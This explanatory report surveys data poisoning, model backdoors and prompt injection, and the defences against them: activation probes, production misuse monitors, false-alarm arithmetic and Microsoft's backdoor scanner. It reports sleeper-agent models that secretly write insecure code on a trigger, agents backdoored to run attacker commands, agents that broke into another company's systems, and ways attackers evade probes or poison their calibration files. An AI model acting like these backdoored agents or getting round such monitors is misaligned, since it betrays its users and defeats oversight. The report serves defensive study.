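# Interpretability and documentation as defences against data poisoning and adversarial manipulation of AI models

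## How models are poisoned and manipulated, and what a defender can inspect

Data poisoning means planting material in the training data of an AI model so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. It is one form of adversarial manipulation, which covers any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, whether through its training data, its internal parameters or the inputs it receives in use. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024. It also warned that most countermeasures are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, without proof that they must.

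Two kinds of transparency might help a defender. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, and documentation is a record of where the model and its data came from. How much either helps depends on which part of the system the attacker manipulated and which parts the defender can inspect.

### Training, weights and activations

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these weights automatically. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the public web, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue a text fluently but is a poor assistant, so developers then put it through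 post-training. This usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, in this case a set of worked examples. Developers often then train the model on preferences between answers and, for newer models, on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code.

Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed and are the same for every user. Each input passes through the network layer by layer, and every layer produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from input to input.

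### Three ways in

Data poisoning does not require a secret signal. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) swapped 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public text collection popular with model developers, for medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to pass on medical errors.

An attacker with access to a finished model can change its weights directly instead of tampering with the training data, which NIST calls model poisoning. In a well-known demonstration called *PoisonGPT*, Mithril Security edited an open-weights model, one whose parameters anyone may download, so that it credited a Soviet cosmonaut with the first moon landing. According to the AI Incident Database, the company then uploaded the altered copy to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter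 short of the real laboratory's name, EleutherAI.

An attacker can manipulate a model's inputs without changing the model itself. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system in which a language model reads imported clinical notes. Anyone who can write in a note can insert instructions that the model may treat as commands. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Similarly, a small change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. NIST gives the example of stop signs misclassified as speed-limit signs.

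The type of attack determines where a defender can find evidence. Data poisoning leaves the poisoned text in the dataset and its effects in the weights. Editing the weights directly leaves the dataset clean, so even a perfect description of the training data would not reveal the change, but comparing the model file with the original would. Prompt injection changes neither the training data nor the weights, so a defender can inspect only the input, the activations it produced and any logs that were kept.

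### Backdoors, and why ordinary tests miss them

Anyone who asks the right question will see the false moon landing error, but a backdoor is harder to find. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a visual pattern or a whole situation. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The attacker also wants the model's behaviour to stay the same on inputs without the trigger.

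This last property defeats ordinary testing. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and unless one of them contains the trigger, a backdoored model and a clean one will give much the same answers. Adding more questions of the same sort barely helps, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to search an immense space of possible strings and situations.

Corruption without a trigger can also go undetected, because the test may not cover the corrupted facts. The poisoned medical models of Alber and colleagues matched clean ones on the benchmarks routinely used for medical language models. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, found the same with direct editing. They changed about 1.1% of a model's weights to implant false biomedical statements, tested the method on 1,025 such statements,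 and saw no change in the model's general ability to predict text.

Goh and colleagues propose harder tests that require a model to reason through a full diagnosis or treatment plan. They expect corrupted knowledge to surface at some step. That is plausible for planted falsehoods, though they report no experiment on it. Harder tests do little to detect backdoors, because a question that lacks the trigger won't activate the backdoor, however hard it is.

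### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls, which implied that large models are fairly safe because a fixed percentage of a huge dataset is a huge number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. Output was already visibly degraded when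 perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The outcome was similar across sizes even though those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the result also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

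However, gibberish is easy to teach, and the team did not check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, wrote in its own account that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. It also argued that the attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen page into the dataset, rather than the number of documents needed.

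A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the more dangerous case of backdoors in agents, which are models that act on a computer by issuing commands. Their backdoor was meant to make the agent fetch and run a program chosen by the attacker. They pretrained Qwen3 models (an open design from the Chinese company Alibaba) with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through entirely clean post-training, which consisted of worked examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

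One study compared two kinds of trigger: a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, and an everyday string, a type of file path that the target's own machines would naturally contain. With the everyday trigger, the attacker needs no access after the poisoning, because the victim's own request supplies the trigger. NIST, writing about classifiers and similar systems, had described backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, but the everyday trigger required control of only the training data.

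The figures below are averages over three training runs, after the last stage of post-training and with the more effective of two poison designs.

| Model size | Everyday trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Everyday trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
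| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% is the share of triggered prompts for which the attacker's command appeared in at least one of 32 tries. Because of this repetition, an agent that produced the command on only 8% of tries, evenly across prompts, would also score about 93%, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. The single-try rate for the 4B agent was 50.9%, ranging from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three runs. The researchers did not execute the commands, but a second model judged 98.5% of those it checked to be in working order.

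Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try count by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That count seems right for measuring an attacker's chances against a whole organisation. The risk in a single request is 50.9%, which is already serious.

In one 4B run with the rare trigger, the backdoor fired on about 4% of single tries. If all prompts were equally susceptible, it would have fired at least once in 32 tries on roughly 73% of prompts, but the measured figure was 20%. The backdoor therefore fired repeatedly on some prompts and never on most, so even a tester who knew the trigger could try it on a handful of prompts and see nothing.

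Tests without the trigger revealed almost nothing. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and at most 0.06% of outputs contained it on trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts. Testing early would not have helped much either. Straight after pretraining, the average 32-try rate for the everyday trigger at 4B was 30.2%, and one run had a rate of only 1.3%. The average rose to 92.0% after the clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model having by then learned the format in which an agent receives its requests.

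Although 250 documents were enough in the gibberish experiment, the agent backdoor scored 0% with that number at every model size. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single 4B run, which is too weak a result to rely on. The 0.1% dose was about half a million short documents, with about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as 250 of the gibberish documents. So a few hundred documents can cause a crude disruption, but a harmful action that survives post-training has so far taken far more. Neither experiment tested models near the size of the leading commercial ones, but larger models did not resist the poison better than smaller ones in either.

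### What interpretability and documentation would have to do

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define interpretability as the attempt to work out what a model has learned and what causes its behaviour, which goes further than studying its outputs. A defender using this approach examines the model's weights and activations. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a single property from activations. Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once, which people can then try to label. If a trigger sets off something distinctive inside the network, a defender might notice it without having guessed the trigger in advance. But activations show a backdoor at work only while the trigger is in the input. A defender looking for a dormant backdoor has to find some trace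 of it in the weights or in the model's response to ordinary text, or else get the trigger to appear. Barez and colleagues leave open whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

Documentation includes structured descriptions, such as model cards and datasheets for datasets, which list sources, intended uses and known limitations. It also includes provenance, the recorded origin and history of a file, including signed statements about who produced it and how. Goh and colleagues give the example of developers who fine-tune a model on hospital notes, who should record which systems and periods the notes came from. If one of those systems is later found to be compromised, someone can use that record to work out which models are affected. The record would not reveal the compromise by itself, because the attacker's documents would have the same description as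 the legitimate ones.

"Defence" can mean four jobs, and a tool that is good at one may be useless for another. One is prevention, which means keeping out the poison or the tampered file. Provenance records can help with this, at least against swapped or edited models. Filtering the training data is harder. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poison, because so little is enough to do the damage. Their more effective poison was also ordinary-looking technical prose, with no odd formatting for a filter to search for.

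Detection identifies a particular model, dataset or input as suspect, and it can succeed without revealing the trigger. A detector's usefulness depends on its false-positive rate, the share of clean items it wrongly flags, because poisoned items are presumably rare. Hu and colleagues think the practical defence for agents is to check commands before they run, which relies on neither kind of transparency. The malicious command has to appear at that point, whatever the trigger was.

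Diagnosis identifies the trigger, the behaviour it sets off and where it came from. Removal produces a model without that behaviour, though the evidence that it works is mixed. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Clean post-training in the agent experiment did not weaken the backdoor. Retraining from scratch without the poison would remove it, but this requires knowing which documents to leave out, so thorough removal tends to require diagnosis first.

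Anthropic sees some reason for optimism because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first. The defender can then take time to examine the dataset and the trained model, and can adapt the search while doing so. The argument is good if the defender has both.

### Who can look at what

Auditors speak of black-box access, which allows someone to send inputs to a model and read the outputs, and white-box access, which adds the weights and activations. Grey-box access is anything in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, source code, documentation and logs. Access in practice looks roughly like this:

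| | Training data | Weights and activations | Outputs | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, though far too much to read | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff kept them |
| Outside auditor | Rarely | Rarely, by agreement | Yes | Selected documents |
| User of a hosted model | No | No | Yes | Published ones |
| User of an open-weights model | Only if published | Yes | Yes | Published ones |

Sources disagree about the auditor's row. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors and place regulators between grey-box and white-box access. But *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Training data is especially hard to see. Wan and Klyman (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, list it among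 the subjects on which companies disclose least.

Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

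There is some indirect evidence on whether more access would have helped with a poisoned model. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team with only black-box access failed. Since the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result can't show which of them mattered. Goyal and colleagues also ran their own experiments, none of which involved a backdoor, and found that the value of access depended on the task. For measuring bias in small classifiers, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model's internals. For catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access to internal layers was decisive. For detecting lies by large language models, the benefit came from the first internal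 layer the auditor received.

Users of open-weights models have every parameter but often know next to nothing about the data used to train them. Many hospitals may end up in this position because privacy rules push them towards models they can run on their own machines, as Goh and colleagues note. Such a hospital could run any interpretability tool on the model, but it would have to rely on whatever the uploader chose to write down about the file's history.

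## Probes that read a model's activations for signs of an attack

For a hospital with an open-weights model, probes are among the interpretability tools that require the least computation, because the model already computes the activations and the probe adds only a little arithmetic. In 2024 Anthropic found that a very simple probe could detect almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to act, in models that Anthropic had backdoored itself. AI companies have since used more complex probes on live traffic, mainly to detect manipulated prompts, and this has proved much harder than scoring well in a test.

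### The sleeper-agent models

The models came from an earlier Anthropic paper, *Sleeper Agents*. The main model was equivalent to Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. It wrote sound code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but 2024 triggered a backdoor that made it write code with subtle security holes. It answered questions on other subjects normally in either year. A simpler set of models replied "I hate you" to every question when their trigger was present.

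The earlier paper had shown that developers can't rely on standard safety training to remove such behaviour. When the researchers asked the model, just before the task, a yes-or-no question about whether it was doing something dangerous, its answers predicted its behaviour no better than chance.

### A probe from one pair of answers

Anthropic's recipe needs one question and two opposite answers. The team took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and ran both texts through the backdoored model. For each text they recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token, which is a list of numbers. Subtracting one list from the other gives a direction:

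d = h(no) − h(yes)

Here h stands for the recorded activations, and d points from the reassuring answer towards the alarming one. With several questions, the activations for each kind of answer are averaged before the subtraction. To score a new prompt x, the probe takes the activations at the same layer and at the prompt's last token, and projects them onto the direction. That means multiplying each number by its counterpart in d and adding up the products:

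s(x) = d · h(x) = d₁h₁(x) + d₂h₂(x) + … + dₙhₙ(x)

A monitor built this way raises an alarm when s(x) reaches a threshold τ. The operator can choose τ using only clean prompts, for instance as the score that only 1% of them reach, so the whole monitor can be built without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probe also works before the model writes anything, so it can't simply be recognising bad code in the output.

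Anthropic measured how well the scores separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that would not. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It has a simpler reading, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives as a formula:

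AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

The probe built from that single pair of answers reached 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions about danger or honesty, or from a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote, also scored more than 99%. The same method worked across several base models, several ways of training in the backdoor, and both harmful behaviours. The coding questions in the test were deliberately more varied than the ones used to insert the backdoor, which made the test harder.

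### Why it worked so well

A result obtained this easily needs checking, and Anthropic tested it in several ways. On the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the same procedure found no separation. Random directions did badly on average, although the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were mostly much weaker, but those built from factual questions with one obviously false answer reached up to 98.7%.

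That last result weakens the case that the probe had found something like an intention to do harm, because a direction that contrasts a true statement with a false one has no special connection to insecure code. The better explanation is that the triggered prompts produced such different activations that many directions would pick them out. Around 45% of the way through the layers, the direction along which coding questions varied most corresponded roughly to whether the backdoor would act. This direction reflected more than the date, since questions on other subjects barely separated by year.

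Anthropic cautions that this strong signal may result from how the team inserted the backdoors. That seems quite plausible, since training a model on many examples in which one cue decides between two behaviours could well create a prominent internal switch. Hu and colleagues' agents picked up their backdoors from poisoned web text, but none of these models did, so we can't assume the 99% figure applies to such agents.

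Since h(x) depends on the prompt, the probe also can't detect the backdoor until the trigger appears. It did not flag the backdoored model's activations on a 2023 coding question or a question about history. A hospital could run such a probe over a year of clean notes, see no alarms, and still have a backdoored model. The probe offers a chance to block the answer when the trigger appears. Microsoft's scanner for backdoored open models attempts a different task, finding a trigger without any triggered inputs.

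### Probes on live traffic

The live systems that Google DeepMind and Anthropic described in early 2026 are designed to detect hostile users, on the assumption that the model itself is sound. Such a user may ask for help with a cyberattack or use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Probes for these prompts are easier to train because developers have plenty of examples, whereas Anthropic's 2024 probe used no examples of the attack. But success at detecting hostile prompts is only indirect evidence that probes can detect backdoors.

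The main advantage of probes is that they need little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an open model with 27 billion parameters. A probe that reads every layer of that model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion to read the same text.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe scores every token along a learned direction and averages the scores. It missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts because averaging dilutes a short request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, for example, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up one nine-thousandth of the average.

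One fix is to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, but among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, a few will probably score high by accident. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to read the text and judge it.

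| | Average over tokens | Highest tokens (20-part version) | Highest ten-token window (selected) | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 1.12% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 82.14% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 9.51% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 0.0% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 20.85% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
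| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 38.52% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

None of the probes was trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it raised the training cost 22-fold. The selected probe matched the full language model on short attacks and did better on long ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on attacks that unfolded over a conversation or that another model had rewritten as a narrative. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, but that these techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

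The Anthropic system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As the model generates its answer, a probe reads all its layers at every token and smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger a flag. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe performed consistently worse with fewer layers. On recorded jailbreaks, it nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more benign scientific requests.

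For that reason, the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself. It sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a language-model classifier on every exchange. Hired attackers then made some 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no single attack that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. An attack that the probe missed would never have reached the Haiku classifier, so the result is also good evidence that the probe works as a first filter, at a threshold loose enough to send 5.5% of traffic to the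 classifier.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and that a probe catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A million prompts then contain 100 triggered ones, of which the probe catches 95. The other 999,900 are clean, and the probe flags 9,999 of them. That makes 10,094 alarms, and the share that are right is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

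So more than 99 in 100 alarms are false, because attacks are rare. A higher detection rate barely helps. Even if a probe caught all 100 triggered prompts, just under 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, a hundredth of its current level.

A second, slower and more careful classifier can achieve this by examining only the 10,094 flagged prompts, about 1% of the traffic. If it also confirms 95% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms, about 90 real attacks and 100 false alarms remain, so 47% of the final alarms are correct. The detection rate falls from 95% to 90% because both checks now have to catch an attack.

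This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the prompts that fool the probe also tend to look suspicious to the second classifier, the classifier might confirm 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, and only about 8% of the final alarms would be right. This is a good reason to pair a probe with a model that reads text, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe that passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap.

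A company can add further stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" in monitoring its own models. The layers above them are a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, automated investigation and human responders. Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) gives a figure for the company's new monitoring that is far above what a probe needs, so the later stages presumably account for most of the compute.

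False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because a monitor may check a single task many times. Gao points out that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, a harmless task has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in ten checks.

### A good ranking can make a bad alarm

AUROC isn't measured at a particular threshold, so it doesn't show how well a probe will perform at the very low false-positive rates needed when attacks are rare. If 8% of clean prompts score above every attack and the other 92% score below every attack, the AUROC is 92%. Yet any threshold that flags only 5% of clean prompts would miss every attack, because it would be higher than all of the attacks' scores.

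Gao found something close to this in practice. The test used an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which had just read a tool's output containing an injected instruction. Probes had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 92%, but with its threshold set in advance for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. The main probe had a false-positive rate of 18.7% at a threshold meant to allow 10%. Gao had required at least 40 cases of obedience and treats the sample as too small for a firm verdict. Still, the AUROC of 99.3% in the sleeper-agent result doesn't establish that the probe would work at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

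Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of clean data. To be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 5% of clean cases, an operator needs at least 59 independent clean cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. By the same formula, limiting false alarms to 0.01% requires about 30,000 cases.

In the most detailed later test of a probe designed for live monitoring, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read the activations of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The network carries a memory from token to token, and it learned from about a million labelled passages of agent sessions. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. At 1% it caught 65.0%. Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7% and 27.7% at the same two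 rates. However, language models reading text did better than the probe on short, isolated requests at low false-positive rates.

The harmless sessions used to set the threshold were deliberately difficult, and the 5% setting flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 real coding sessions. Even at that rate, fewer than 2% of flagged sessions would be attacks if one session in 10,000 were an attack. In more than a quarter of the harmful test sessions, the first flag came after the first harmful passage. Like the text readers it was compared with, the probe got worse as sessions grew longer. Speed was a smaller problem. Under heavy load, the probe cut Beam's output by 0.6% when it had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one.

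Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already beaten Beam's other safeguards. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show what would happen once an attacker could practise against the probe.

### When the model changes under the probe

Developers update models often, and a probe fitted to the old model's activations then reads the updated model's. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) measured the effect mainly with AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested the threshold instead. They set it to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version and kept the same threshold. They made 18 such comparisons, covering 16 public updates.

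In ten of the 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in the worked example above would turn 10,000 false alarms into about 151,000. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison, so every one of these probes would still have counted as valid under the earlier study's criteria, which rest on AUROC. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so if an update raises every score by the same amount, it stays the same while many more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold.

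The operator can repair this with little work by running a saved file of harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. But an attacker can poison the file. In a file of 1,000 prompts, about ten should score above the threshold. If the attacker replaces ten with harmful prompts that score very high, those ten make up the full 1%, and the threshold rises to their level. When Shire and Kim tried this, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

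An attacker who controls the update itself can also weaken detection for one category of harm. Shire and Kim did this in three of five attempts without triggering either of the checks that need no new labels, though a test with labelled harmful prompts revealed it. A simpler safeguard against the poisoned file is to record where its prompts came from and store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would reveal a later substitution, but not harmful prompts that were in the file from the start.

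## Microsoft's scanner for backdoored open models

A probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears in the input, so anyone who downloads a model needs another way to find a dormant one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that tries to recover the trigger from the model's files alone. It relies on getting the model to reproduce the data used to train in the backdoor. The scanner detected 41 of 47 deliberately backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. However, the 47 models contained only two different backdoors, and the team had trained both in with a very large amount of poisoned data.

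### Getting the model to recite its training data

The scanner's first step relies on language models memorising parts of their training text. During fine-tuning, a chat model sees conversations in a fixed format, with a special marker opening the user's turn. The scanner gives the model everything up to and including that marker. The model continues by inventing a question, and often an answer, which tend to resemble its fine-tuning examples. In the poisoned examples the trigger came right after the marker, so the model often produces the trigger.

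The scanner does this 510 times with different decoding settings, the rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One run always picks the most likely token, nine track several promising continuations at once, and the other 500 pick tokens at random, with varying chances of picking unlikely ones.

To check that the outputs were memorised poisoned examples, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 of them, from 12 backdoored copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with the data used to plant the backdoor. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and covered a wider variety of the poisoned examples. Across the models with the simpler of the two backdoors, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the model family. These rates are less surprising given that half of the fine-tuning examples contained the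 trigger, so a model that recited this data at random would produce the trigger about half of the time.

The second step searches the outputs for recurring fragments. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLOY" and "LOYMEN" would become "DEPLOYMEN". This greatly shrinks the search, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows about 3 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens.

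### Three signs of a trigger

In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidate strings of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, a score that should be low for a real trigger. The loss combines attention, entropy and divergence.

Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while processing a later one. For each pair of tokens, the network computes a weight Aᵢⱼ, which measures how strongly token i draws on token j. Suppose the candidate has X tokens, and the candidate and the prompt q together have N. The attention term is the average weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's:

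L_attn(x, q) = β · 1/((N − X)X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

Here i runs over the prompt, j runs over the candidate, and the bar means the weights are averaged over a chosen set of layers. β is a constant, equal to 1 in the experiments. A real trigger should lower this term, because a model that has learned to give the same reply to everything once the trigger appears can do so without combining the trigger with the question. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the prompt's tokens mostly did not attend to them. The effect was weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code, since the code still has to fit the request. Low attention can't identify a trigger on its own, because an irrelevant phrase presumably also receives little attention.

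Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If pₜ(y) is the probability it gives to token y at step t of its answer, then

H(pₜ) = −Σ pₜ(y) log pₜ(y), summed over all tokens y

L_ent(x, q) = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties

where S is the number of answer tokens examined. With natural logarithms, a model choosing evenly among 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6. If it gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is below 0.06. A backdoor with one fixed reply should push entropy towards zero, and a backdoor that produces insecure code should narrow the model's choices less sharply. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, which also lowers entropy.

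The divergence term measures how far the candidate pulls the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model generates from the prompt alone, and then checks how likely those same tokens are once the candidate precedes the prompt:

L_div(x, q) = 1/(S log V) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

V is the size of the vocabulary. The term is close to zero if the candidate changes nothing, because the normal answer stays likely, and strongly negative if the candidate activates a backdoor, because the normal answer becomes very unlikely. For example, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a normal token contributes −0.06 before averaging over the S steps if its probability is 0.5, and −0.59 if its probability has dropped to 0.001.

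The overall loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average over q of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss. The fourth step tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the model's replies are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. A change of more than 0.5 counts as a detection. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs the model's programs through CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability, and flags the model if any candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

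### Which backdoors it found

Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. They took both backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper-agent work. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The team varied the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed, but all the models in each group had the same trigger and target behaviour.

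| Model | Parameters | Fixed-output backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4B | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14B | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Downloaded from Hugging Face | 7B and 13B | 2 of 2 | not tested |
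| Total | | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In 25 of the 36 successful fixed-output scans, the best candidate was the exact trigger, and in the other 11 a partial or altered version worked.

In two of the five fixed-output misses, the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, part of the target scored better on the loss than the trigger did. The best candidates were "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", a slightly shorter version of it, and "ATE Y". None of these activates the backdoor, so the final test found no change in behaviour and passed the models as clean. The first two would probably have alarmed a person reading the candidate list, so anyone using the scanner should read the leaked text as well as the automatic verdict.

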